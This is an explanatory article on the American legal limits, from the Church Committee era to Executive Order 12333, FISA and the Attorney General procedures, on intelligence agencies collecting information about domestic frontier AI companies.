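# Legal limits on intelligence agencies monitoring their own country's AI companies

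## What intelligence agencies do, and why domestic AI companies are different

Intelligence agencies collect information for their governments, much of it in secret and most of it about other countries. Democracies mostly let them spy on foreigners but restrict them from spying on the country's own citizens and companies. The American restrictions long predate concern about AI companies, but they still apply to them, including the frontier labs, which are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

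DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency, does not need a judge's permission to intercept the messages that DeepSeek's engineers send one another inside China. Its authority comes from *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President Ronald Reagan signed and George W. Bush amended heavily in 2008. NSA mainly uses the order to collect foreigners' communications that take place entirely outside the United States, according to *Executive Order 12333*, a page on the agency's website. In 2013, NSA did most of its interception under the order alone, according to its *Legal Fact Sheet* (2013), an internal document that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained through a lawsuit.

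OpenAI, based in San Francisco, is like Anthropic a "United States person", a legal category that includes citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country. To wiretap OpenAI for intelligence purposes, the government would need an order from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a 2026 booklet from the intelligence agencies, explains that the government would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or the agent of one. Wanting to learn about OpenAI's next model would not meet that standard. The executive order also bars the NSA and the CIA from collecting foreign intelligence for the purpose of learning about the domestic activities of United States persons.

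### The American agencies

Four American agencies and offices matter most to AI companies:

- The NSA intercepts communications and other electronic signals. Its director also oversees the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects foreign intelligence, chiefly from human sources, and may not carry out internal security work inside the United States.
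- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) coordinates the hunt for foreign spies inside the country, and it is also a police force that investigates federal crimes.
- The Director of National Intelligence leads all the intelligence agencies and sets their priorities, but the director's own office may collect information only openly or from public sources.

The President's order allows all intelligence agencies to collect, keep or share information about United States persons only under written procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

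### Foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement

The order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or persons. Whether a discovery qualifies therefore depends on whom it is about. The discovery that DeepSeek had trained a model that could break into a power grid's computers would be foreign intelligence, but the same discovery about OpenAI would not by itself be, even if the President badly wanted the information.

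Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying, sabotage and covert influence by foreign powers. An American lab can be central to this work, usually as the victim. In December 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the labs on defence (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Law enforcement, by contrast, starts from a suspected crime and aims at a prosecution.

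One case can involve foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before Anthropic went public in November 2026, it warned investors that people using false identities had been applying for jobs there and that it expected more of them. If one such applicant worked for a foreign spy service and got the job, information about the service's plans for Anthropic's secrets would be foreign intelligence, which the NSA or the CIA could look for abroad. Finding the employee and limiting the damage would be counterintelligence, which is mainly the FBI's job inside the United States. The FBI would also arrest the employee, which would be law enforcement.

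The FBI's double role matters because the executive order's limits on spying do not apply to law enforcement. If agents had good reason to suspect a lab itself of a crime, they could ask a judge for a search warrant, as they could with a bank.

### Targets and incidental collection

A target is the person or entity an agency sets out to collect information about. An agency that monitors a target's conversations also collects what other people say to the target. When it lawfully collects a protected person's communications or information this way, officials call it incidental collection.

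*Incidental Collection in a Targeted Intelligence Program*, an official explainer, gives an example that could easily involve an AI lab. The government is monitoring a foreign hacker abroad, and the hacker breaks into an American company. The government now has the company's name and contact details, although it never targeted the company, and officials can use them to warn it. They can't treat the discovery as permission to start monitoring the Americans involved. To wiretap an American who turns up in this way, they would have to go to the FISA court and show probable cause. The explainer concerns Section 702 of FISA, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad who use American email and telephone services, but incidental collection happens in every kind of communications surveillance.

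Agencies then have to follow minimisation rules, which limit how long they keep information about protected persons and how widely they share it. In intelligence reports, analysts usually replace an American name with a phrase such as "named U.S. person #1". Revealing the name to an authorised reader is called unmasking. Masking may not hide much when there are so few frontier labs. If a report describes an unnamed American company's most advanced AI model, the reader has only a handful of companies to guess from.

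The ACLU objects to the word "incidental" because it suggests an accident. The organisation argues that the government often knows it will probably sweep up Americans' communications, for instance when it intercepts a phone call with one end in the United States. The complaint about the word is fair, since "incidental" describes only whom the agency was targeting, not whether it foresaw collecting other people's communications or how many it collected. Nobody outside the agencies can check the amount, and apparently nobody inside can either. The agencies concede in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* that they have not produced an accurate estimate of how many Americans' communications they collect this way.

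### Three ways for a government to learn about a company

A company can agree to share information with a government, a law can compel it to, or an agency can collect the information covertly.

Consent is the simplest of these legally, because the executive order allows agencies to collect information about United States persons who agree to it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google voluntarily told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models under agreements with their developers. The administration asked the labs to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA also tests models under a voluntary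 programme and wants access to all models, according to an August report by DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

The obvious weakness of consent is that the company decides what to share. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe information flowing only outward from the companies, and only when they choose to share it. But a company may also find it hard to refuse a government that could regulate it, so "voluntary" sharing can involve a fair amount of pressure.

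Compulsion avoids the first problem, at least on paper, but until recently there was little of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies use internally, found no governance of such use. Later that year the governors of California and New York signed laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, under which large developers must send officials quarterly summaries about their internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper found that the two laws, as they stood in January 2026, required summaries of risk but not the test data behind them, and did not provide for anyone to verify the summaries independently. At a nuclear power plant, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and see the monitoring data as it comes in.

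Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that even a regulator with strong powers faces. Officials must know roughly what a company has before they can demand the right records, but often they can learn this only by demanding the records. Search warrants have a similar limitation, since investigators need grounds for suspicion to get one.

That leaves covert methods, such as intercepting messages, searching in secret and recruiting insiders. American agencies can use more or less all of these against DeepSeek in China, but nearly every one is restricted when the target is an American lab. For example, the President's order bars an intelligence officer from joining an American organisation on an agency's behalf without disclosing the connection to the people who run it, unless procedures approved by the Attorney General allow it and the agency's head or a delegate finds it essential to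 a lawful purpose. Even then, the officer may not try to influence what the organisation does, except in a lawful FBI investigation or when the organisation is made up mainly of foreigners and acts for a foreign power. An agency may not ask an outsider to do what the order forbids, but it may buy a company's services without revealing that the customer is an intelligence agency.

### What outsiders cannot see

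When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, and competitors analyze it. A model that only the company's own staff use produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, and regulators have no reliable way to discover on their own that it exists. The internal model may also be riskier. Labs often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they can give internal systems permissions that customers' chatbots don't get, such as starting a training run.

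So a government would first want to know what the labs have and have not released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for companies to answer, including how their internal models differ from the public ones in areas such as hacking, roughly how many employees can use the internal models, which uses the company forbids, and whether anyone has tested the safeguards by seriously trying to beat them.

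Officials would also want to know how much of the company's research AI is doing. If a lab's models help to build better models, which then help to build even better ones, the lab could pull far ahead with little outward sign. The public evidence is mostly figures that companies have chosen to release. By the start of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI was generating about 90% of the company's code. Anthropic later put its staff's average productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model at four times.

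Charnock and colleagues suggest more informative measures: the share of a company's internal computing that goes to the models doing its research and engineering, how long those models work without a human steering them (seconds, hours or days), and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Labs have reasons to keep these numbers private. The numbers could expose their research strategy, and rivals might hurry if they learned that one lab had shifted heavily towards internal use. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish summaries and share the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders.

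Employees already know much of this, but the government may not hear it from them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical emergency in which a new model speeds up a lab's research tenfold. Some of the staff are alarmed about national security but don't know whom in government to contact.

Dangerous capabilities are just as hard to spot from outside. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA has some of the best code-breaking technology in the world, yet by VandeHei's account it was the labs that alerted the agency. The discussions had been going on since the summer but stayed secret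 for months, so an outside expert would have had nothing to examine until the December warnings.

Finally, a government will want to know whether a foreign power could steal the work. The most valuable thing to steal is often a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief with a copy can run the model. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might take the encryption research as well. The labs have tightened security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, Constantin reports, and Meta keeps its superintelligence lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. A visitor can see the turnstiles but can't judge whether they would stop a professional thief. Theft differs from the other things on a government's list because the thief usually reports to someone abroad, so an agency that is watching foreign spies may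 learn of the theft without ever targeting the lab.

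## The Church Committee and the origins of the American limits

The limits in the President's order date from the 1970s, when two investigations found that agencies meant to watch foreigners had been watching Americans. In 1975 President Gerald Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to examine what the CIA had been doing inside the United States. The Senate set up a broader inquiry under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho.

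The Rockefeller Commission's *Summary of Findings, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1975) held that the great majority of the CIA's domestic activities were within its legal authority, though some were "plainly unlawful". The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), which also covered the FBI, the NSA and the Army, was more critical, concluding that the agencies had spied on too many people and that officials had ignored the law for long periods. Most of the targets were political, such as civil rights groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Companies appear in both investigations, mostly as the agencies' helpers.

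### Operation SHAMROCK

For almost thirty years, three telegraph companies gave the American government copies of international telegrams under an arrangement codenamed SHAMROCK. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* gives the fullest account and calls SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans.

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international message. The Army wanted to keep part of that access in peacetime, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York. An official at ITT refused. The representatives then persuaded Western Union to cooperate, went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that didn't. ITT's president agreed that day, provided that the Attorney General found the plan legal, and RCA's president gave a similar answer.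 The companies' lawyers had advised against taking part, and the executives worried that the telegraph workers' union would find out and expose them. All three companies were taking part by early October, although the committee found no document showing that the Attorney General had given the assurance.

The companies asked for protection again in 1947. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office tried to get Congress to relax the law against disclosing telegrams. A Senate committee approved the change in closed session, but Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. The companies received assurances once more in 1949 and apparently never asked again.

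Each company handed over its messages differently. RCA gave the Army office space in New York, where government staff picked out foreign messages by hand from paper tapes of the company's international traffic. ITT supplied copies of its traffic for the government to sort and microfilm. Western Union's employees ran the microfilm camera, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. Western Union handed over much less than the other two, only certain foreign traffic and, from 1959, everything going to one country.

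The NSA inherited the arrangement when Truman created the agency in 1952. While people sorted the messages by hand, the volume gave ordinary customers some protection. That changed in the mid-1960s, when RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, which the NSA could copy and search electronically for particular names, including Americans' names. At first, couriers took the tapes to NSA headquarters in Maryland and back to New York on the same day. In 1966 the CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan, under the guise of a television tape company, so the NSA could copy the tapes there.

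In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. Nobody knows the total for the whole period. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the programme on 15 May 1975. The NSA said that the programme was no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown.

Hardly anyone had been supervising SHAMROCK. Louis Tordella, the NSA official chiefly responsible for the programme, testified that as far as he knew no President since Truman had heard of it. In 1968 a vice president at Western Union's international company came across the NSA's microfilm machine and tried to find out whose it was. The courier said that he came from the Defense Department and didn't know the basis for the arrangement. The NSA assured the Church Committee in 1975 that it had examined all its documents on SHAMROCK, but in March 1976, just as the committee's report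 was going to press, it produced another file that a lower-level employee had been holding.

### MINARET, CHAOS and COINTELPRO

Other agencies supplied most of the names that the NSA searched for, on what officials called watch lists. In the early 1960s the FBI submitted the names of Americans and American businesses that had dealings with Cuba. The FBI wrote in an internal 1962 memo that regular lists of firms doing business there would be especially helpful. The lists grew in 1967, when the Army asked whether foreign governments were behind the antiwar and civil rights movements. In 1969 the NSA gave the work the codename MINARET.

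About 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list between 1967 and 1973, and the FBI supplied about 950 of them. The NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973. It had destroyed its earlier material. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters. When the Attorney General questioned the programme's legality in 1973, the NSA replied that it had collected the Americans' messages "as an incidental and unintended act". It had in fact been searching for those Americans by name, which gives some basis for the ACLU's suspicion of the word "incidental".

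CHAOS was the CIA's own search for foreign influence on American dissidents, from 1967 to 1973. The agency indexed about 300,000 people in a computer system and opened separate files on roughly 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups. According to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a history of American counterintelligence, the agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, found no evidence that foreigners controlled American radical groups.

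Under COINTELPRO, the FBI not only collected information but also tried to disrupt groups and ruin individuals. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and tried to get people fired by denouncing their political beliefs to their employers. The bureau also waged a long campaign to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. as a civil rights leader. FBI headquarters built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. The Church Committee noted that the FBI carried out over 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, yet the government had not prosecuted anyone since 1957 under the main laws meant to justify them.

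MINARET and CHAOS were both based on a reasonable-sounding question about foreign influence, but both ended up gathering information about ordinary domestic politics. Officials could ask a similar question about almost any AI lab with foreign investors or staff.

### Companies as helpers

The telegraph companies and the NSA both told the Church Committee that the companies had received no money or favours, and the companies said they had acted out of patriotism. They seem to have believed that the government was extracting only foreign messages. In its first public account of SHAMROCK, the Church Committee (1975) said that officials had given the companies this impression at the outset. But nobody at the companies could recall asking whether the NSA was reading their American customers' telegrams, and the NSA did not volunteer the information.

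Other businesses helped in other ways. The chairman of a national magazine, whom an FBI memo called "our good friend", helped the bureau suppress an unfavourable article. Some private companies let CIA officers pose as their employees, according to the Rockefeller Commission's *Domestic Activities of the Directorate of Operations*.

Not all the telegraph companies were willing at first. ITT refused, then changed its mind under pressure. Agencies also sometimes targeted companies, including firms that traded with Cuba and a Washington law firm that the FBI wiretapped during the Kennedy administration. Still, SHAMROCK mainly harmed the telegraph companies' customers. An AI company that stores its users' conversations is in a similar position. It might readily help an agency read them while objecting strongly to surveillance of its own research.

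The committee also considered whether companies deserve as much privacy as people. By 1976 the NSA was removing American names, including company names, from nearly all its reports. If an intercepted message showed that an American executive was negotiating to sell a foreign government large quantities of a crucial material, should U.S. officials be able to learn the company's name? The committee left that question open. It would be just as hard to answer today if the executive were selling an AI model's weights.

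### The CIA's open interviews

The CIA could learn openly from American companies by asking them. Allen Dulles, who later ran the agency, raised the idea in closed congressional hearings in 1947. He said that American businesses sent people all over the world and that there ought to be a way to collect what they learned. Congressman Carter Manasco agreed that the CIA could go to Chicago and talk to the presidents of machinery firms with foreign offices. The National Security Council, the President's committee on defence and foreign policy, gave the CIA this job in 1948, as the Rockefeller Commission's *The Sources of CIA Authority* recounts.

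By 1975 a division of the CIA was interviewing people from offices around the country that were listed in the local phone book. Its officers nearly always gave their real names and said they worked for the CIA. A typical interview was with someone who had just returned from an interesting trip abroad. The CIA did not pay, apart from an occasional contribution to travel costs, and the Rockefeller Commission found no sign that it used pressure or gave favours. A company could set conditions, which the division recorded in the company's file, and the division took care to protect commercial secrets. It had about 50,000 active files and an index of some 150,000 names.

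The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis* explains that the service existed to collect information about foreign countries, and that it could collect this from sources in the United States. A CIA officer could openly ask an OpenAI researcher what she had seen on a visit to a Chinese lab, but a question about OpenAI's own unreleased models would normally fall outside the service's purpose, even if she was willing to answer it.

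Even this service was drawn into CHAOS. In 1969 the division opened a file for tips it was receiving about Black militants, and the CHAOS staff soon asked for information about student groups and the radical press as well, including purely domestic background. Several officers objected that this was the FBI's job. In March 1971 the division told its offices to limit this reporting to foreign involvement, and it closed the file in 1974 after about 400 reports. The trouble with the reports was that consenting sources were describing people who had not consented. The Rockefeller Commission considered the reporting on dissidents improper but the rest of the service valid and necessary.

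### The 1947 ban on internal security functions

The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, gives the agency "no police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". Congress did not want a secret police, and Representative Clarence Brown worried aloud that a President might use the agency as his own gestapo. Some members also wanted to keep the CIA out of the FBI's jurisdiction.

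The Act left "internal security functions" undefined, and the Rockefeller Commission proposed to judge each activity by its principal purpose. Under this test, the CIA may not act mainly to prosecute crimes or to guard against domestic unrest. It may act mainly to collect foreign intelligence or to protect its own security, within limits, even if a police force might do the same thing. So whether a CIA file on an American company breaks the law depends on why the agency compiled the file and how it uses it. The CIA may also tell the FBI about a crime it comes across in its proper work.

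The commission could not determine whether the CIA was allowed to secretly collect foreign intelligence inside the United States. The Act neither authorised nor prohibited it, and the National Security Council had never assigned the task. The commission recognised that broad wording had let the CIA adapt to new needs, but blamed the ambiguity for some of the agency's misconduct.

The ban also did not apply to the NSA, which Truman had set up with a top-secret directive and which had no charter from Congress. Its general counsel told the Church Committee that no statute controlled or limited the agency's interception work, and only internal policy kept it from intercepting messages that began and ended in the United States.

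### The Keith case

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1967 that it protects private conversations from electronic eavesdropping. But successive administrations thought they did not need a warrant when national security was at stake.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up that claim in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the Keith case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. The government had charged a man named Plamondon with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its agents had overheard him on wiretaps that the Attorney General had approved without going to a judge. The government argued that the President could order such surveillance to protect the country from domestic subversion, that judges lacked the expertise to assess it, and that telling them about it would risk leaks.

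All eight justices who took part ruled against the government. Justice Lewis Powell accepted in his opinion that the President has to protect the country and that wiretaps can help. But he wrote that the officials who investigate a threat should not be the only ones to decide when to wiretap, especially since "domestic security" is so vague that they might use it against political opponents. He also rejected the argument about expertise, reasoning that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a court, they might not have probable cause.

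Powell limited the ruling to domestic organisations, by which he meant groups of American citizens with no significant connection to a foreign power. The Court expressed no opinion on surveillance of foreign powers or their agents. Powell also suggested that Congress could write separate rules for security wiretaps and have a specially designated court approve the wiretaps.

Lower courts had to decide the foreign cases, and some held that the government needed no warrant. In *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975), however, a federal appeals court required one. The government had wiretapped the Jewish Defense League, an American group, on the ground that its activities affected foreign relations. The court held that it needed a warrant because the group was neither a foreign power's agent nor working with one. The ruling matters for AI companies because an American lab could also have a large effect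 on foreign relations without being anyone's agent.

### The orders of 1976 to 1981

The Rockefeller Commission had recommended that the President prohibit the CIA from collecting information about the domestic activities of American citizens, with a few exceptions. Ford's order of February 1976, the first of the executive orders on intelligence, was broader. It applied to the foreign intelligence agencies generally and protected American companies as well as citizens. But one of its exceptions, which did not apply to individuals, allowed the agencies to collect information about companies if it amounted to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

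Congress created permanent committees to oversee the agencies, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976 and its House counterpart in 1977. In January 1978 President Jimmy Carter replaced Ford's order with a stricter one that gave the Attorney General more control and told agencies to use the least intrusive means possible. FISA became law that October. It created a special court and dealt with much of what the Keith ruling had left open.

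In December 1981, Reagan replaced Carter's order with Executive Order 12333, which put more emphasis on collecting intelligence and loosened some of the restrictions. It still required the Attorney General to approve each agency's procedures.

The Church Committee had wanted Congress to write the limits into law. In February 1980, four senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2284* (1980), a bill to put the intelligence agencies on a statutory footing, but it did not pass. As a result, although a statute protects American companies from wiretapping, many of the other rules are in an order that any President can rewrite.

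### Is there a wall against domestic spying?

These limits on domestic spying are less solid than the "wall" they are sometimes called. Some activities are forbidden outright, such as police work by the CIA and wiretaps on purely domestic organisations for security reasons without a judge's approval. Opening first-class mail without a warrant is also illegal, and the Rockefeller Commission found no exception for national security.

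Most other domestic monitoring is regulated rather than banned. Agencies can keep files on American companies within set rules, and can wiretap them with the FISA court's approval. The reforms of the 1970s also restricted the FBI's domestic security investigations but did not end them.

The phrase can also be confused with a different "wall", which separated intelligence investigators from criminal investigators and prosecutors. That wall developed in the 1980s and 1990s from a fear that prosecutors would use FISA wiretaps to get around the stricter rules for criminal cases. The Justice Department formalised it in 1995, and Congress and the courts largely dismantled it after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

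That wall limited what officials could do with information they had already lawfully collected. Suppose the FBI was wiretapping a Chinese spy in the 1990s and heard an engineer at an American company offer him trade secrets. The agents might have had trouble working with the prosecutors who wanted to charge the engineer. They would have much less trouble today, but the engineer's employer is no easier to wiretap unless it is working for a foreign power.

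## How US law protects an AI company as a "United States person"

An AI company counts as a United States person if it is incorporated in the United States. The nationality of its staff and shareholders and the location of its data centres make no difference. If DeepSeek incorporated a subsidiary in Delaware, the subsidiary would be a United States person too, unless the Chinese government directed and controlled it.

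Two definitions matter. FISA, which governs court-approved surveillance, has one in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* of the Act's terms. The President's order has another, which applies to whatever agencies collect, keep or share about Americans. Citizens qualify under both, but the wording differs for everyone else:

| | FISA | The President's order |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign residents | People with lawful permanent residence | People whom the agency knows to be permanent residents |
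| Unincorporated groups | A "substantial number" of members are citizens or permanent residents | Citizens or permanent residents "substantially" make up the group |
| Companies | Incorporated in the United States, unless they belong to a foreign government or faction or a foreign government openly acknowledges controlling them | Incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them |

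The order defines "United States person" in section 3.5(k) as amended in 2008, but many online copies predate that amendment. The Federation of American Scientists' copy, *United States Intelligence Activities* (1981), is Reagan's original text, which has its definitions in section 3.4. *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 law review article by Feldman, still cites the old section number.

### Companies under secret foreign control

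FISA lists seven kinds of "foreign power". One is an organisation that a foreign government openly acknowledges directing and controlling. Another is an organisation that a foreign government directs and controls, whether or not it admits this. A company loses its status as a United States person under the first of these entries but not the second.

If a foreign government secretly ran an AI start-up incorporated in Delaware, FISA would class the start-up as both a foreign power and a United States person. Executive Order 12333 would not class it as a United States person, because the order excludes companies controlled by a foreign government, whether the control is open or secret.

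The start-up's status as a United States person under FISA would not prevent a wiretap, since the court can approve surveillance of a foreign power. But agencies that intercepted its messages under FISA would have to follow the minimisation rules and often mask its name in reports. Information gathered under the order alone would not have this protection, and the agency would decide for itself whether the foreign government was in control. FISA's cautious approach makes some sense, because secret control is hard to prove and an agency that guesses wrong is spying on an ordinary American company.

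### What the order lets agencies collect

Section 2.3 of the order requires the Attorney General procedures and lists ten kinds of information about United States persons that the procedures must let agencies handle.

The list begins with information that is public or that the person concerned has agreed to provide. The NSA can read a lab's research papers, job advertisements and court filings, accept whatever the lab chooses to hand over, and presumably subscribe to its chatbot like any other customer. The order doesn't specify who can consent on a company's behalf. A chief executive surely can, but an engineer who informally describes an unreleased model to a CIA officer probably can't.

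The next entry is foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, "including such information concerning corporations or other commercial organizations". Ford's order had a similar exception for companies. The word "such" keeps this entry fairly narrow, because information about a company qualifies only if it is also foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. For example, if a Gulf state's investment fund is negotiating to buy a lab's models, the fund's plans are foreign intelligence and an agency can record the lab's part in the deal, but the lab's test results for its next model would not qualify.

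The same entry contains the ban on studying Americans' domestic activities. The FBI normally collects foreign intelligence that the government can get only inside the United States. Other agencies may collect it if it is significant, but not in order to learn about "the domestic activities of United States persons". Training a model in a Texas data centre is plainly a domestic activity. Selling the model to the Gulf fund is harder to classify, and the order does not define "domestic activities".

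The ban depends on the agency's purpose, so an agency that learned about the lab while genuinely investigating the fund would not have broken it. It also seems not to bind the FBI, because it applies to "such elements", which most naturally means the other agencies. A government lawyer could argue that the ban does not cover a wiretap overseas, since it appears in a sentence about collection inside the United States. That argument would help an agency little, because information about a lab's purely domestic work isn't foreign intelligence, wherever the agency collects it.

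Several of the other entries could affect AI companies in less obvious ways:

- Agencies may keep information from "overhead reconnaissance not directed at specific United States persons". A satellite survey of power stations in Texas could lawfully show a lab's new data centre. If an agency pointed the satellite at the data centre to find out what the lab was building, it would need a different justification.
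- Agencies may collect information inside the United States about their own contractors and the contractors' employees, if they need it to stop leaks about intelligence sources and methods. A lab that sells models to the CIA therefore gives up some of its protection against the CIA.
- An agency may collect information about a potential source to judge whether she is suitable. She might be an American AI researcher with friends at a Chinese lab.
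- Agencies may collect information that they need to protect the safety of any person or organisation. The order mentions victims of terrorism but does not limit the entry to them. Officials who believed that a lab's model was about to hurt people might rely on this, although they would still need a lawful way to get the information.

### How agencies may collect it

Agencies must use the least intrusive methods feasible when they work inside the United States or direct those methods at United States persons abroad. The Defense Department's manual ranks public sources and consent first, then cooperative third parties, then other methods that need no warrant, and finally methods that need a warrant or the Attorney General's approval. So if a lab would answer a letter, the agency should write to it rather than use a more intrusive method. But the agency judges what is feasible, and a lab's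 refusal to answer makes the next method easier to justify.

The order also limits which agencies may use particular methods. The CIA may not carry out electronic surveillance inside the United States except for training, testing and countering surveillance by others. Only the FBI may secretly search premises or follow a United States person inside the country, with a few exceptions, mostly for the military and the agencies' own staff and contractors. The CIA therefore could not follow a lab's American chief executive through San Francisco, though it might be able to do so in Dubai, but only to obtain significant foreign intelligence that it could not reasonably get another way.

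The rule against joining an organisation without disclosing an intelligence connection covers "any organization in the United States", whether or not it is a United States person, so it would seem to protect a British lab's office in San Francisco. Each agency's procedures must specify the exceptions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its procedures in January 2021, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases procedures for conducting intelligence activities*.

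### The Attorney General procedures

NSA's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2022) is the agency's edition of Defense Department Manual 5240.01, which covers all military intelligence. Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Defense Secretary Ashton Carter approved the manual in 2016. The first of its ten procedures is a general introduction, the next three cover collecting, keeping and sharing information about United States persons, and the last six cover particular techniques.

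The NSA may not use four of those techniques: concealed monitoring, physical searches, mail searches and physical surveillance. That leaves electronic surveillance and undisclosed participation in organisations. The NSA also may not collect information about United States persons "solely for the purpose of monitoring activities protected by the First ...", which would include publishing research and campaigning against an AI bill. An official could get around the word "solely" by finding a second purpose. A separate rule forbids any intelligence activity, including reporting to the White House, that is meant to affect American politics. A White House fighting with a lab over regulation therefore could not lawfully ask the NSA for material to use against the lab.

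The manual does not cover some of the NSA's work, including its director's job of securing sensitive government computer systems. If the NSA examined a lab's model only to protect those systems, the manual's procedures might not apply.

The rules on keeping and sharing information apply once an agency has "collected" it. The order does not define the word, but Feldman finds that the agencies' procedures define it in broadly similar ways. Under them, an agency collects information when it receives it. Data that merely passes through a system doesn't count, nor does material that an employee looks at without saving or using.

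AI models fit this scheme badly. Interim guidance that ODNI issued in November 2024 does not treat an agency that acquires a commercial model as having collected all the personal information in the model's training data. But if the agency trains the model further on information about United States persons, the guidance requires it to follow the usual rules for that information. Feldman argues that those rules make no sense for a model, because training turns the data into weights and leaves no separate records that an agency could look up or delete. Feldman expects cautious agencies to give up on developing their own models and buy from companies instead.

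The worry behind the guidance is reasonable, because models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. Feldman accepts this but thinks technical safeguards can manage the risk. If Feldman is right about the effect on agencies, rules meant to protect Americans' privacy will make the agencies more dependent on the labs.

### When FISA requires a court order

FISA requires an order from its special court for four kinds of electronic surveillance. For an American lab in the United States, the most important is surveillance that deliberately targets the lab and intercepts calls or messages it could reasonably expect to be private. The order is required wherever the interception happens, so the NSA cannot avoid the court by tapping the lab's traffic on a cable in Marseille. The other three are wiretaps inside the country on messages to or from anyone there, interception of purely domestic radio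 communications, and monitoring with devices such as hidden microphones. Section 702 removes the need for individual orders only when the target is a foreigner abroad.

The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and that the target uses the phone line or account in question. A foreigner can be an agent merely by working for a foreign government, but a United States person must knowingly do something on a short list, such as gathering secrets for a foreign power in a way that may break American criminal law, committing sabotage, or helping someone else do either. The court may not base its finding solely on activities that the First Amendment protects. Orders against United States persons last up to 90 days and can be renewed. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve surveillance at once but must apply to the court within seven days. Similar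 rules govern secret physical searches.

The government must also be looking for "foreign intelligence information", which FISA defines more strictly than the order defines foreign intelligence. Information about a United States person must be necessary, not merely relevant, to protecting the country against certain foreign threats, or to its defence or foreign affairs. If it is needed for defence or foreign affairs, it must also concern a foreign power or territory. In 2024 Congress added the international drug trade to the list of threats, which did not include AI as of January 2026.

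Until Congress changed the law in July 2008, the Attorney General could approve surveillance of a United States person abroad without going to a court. The government now needs a FISA court order, as it does for surveillance inside the United States. The order for surveillance abroad is somewhat easier to get, because the target can also be an officer or employee of a foreign power. An American researcher who moved abroad to work for a foreign government's AI institute could qualify as a target without doing any spying. The judge also cannot review the methods the agency will use overseas.

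President Bush amended Executive Order 12333 three weeks after Congress made this change. Aftergood's *A New Executive Order on Intelligence Activities* (2008) reports the ACLU's complaint that the new text weakened protections against domestic spying, while ODNI's *Civil Liberties and Privacy Information Paper* presents the protections that the revision contained. One disputed change concerns surveillance under FISA. The 1981 order required such surveillance to comply with both the Act and the order, but the 2008 text mentions only the Act. *2008's New and Improved EO 12333*, from the national security blog emptywheel, concludes that the order's other limits no longer apply to FISA surveillance. That reading is plausible but not the only one, since section 2.3 still covers all information about United States persons and makes no exception for FISA.

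### Five organisations and one question

Suppose that the NSA wants to know how well an organisation's unreleased model can break into computers.

If the organisation is a Delaware company headquartered in San Francisco, both definitions protect it, so the NSA would have to ask the company or study its public products. The protection would also cover a London branch that was not a separate company, since it would be part of the same American corporation.

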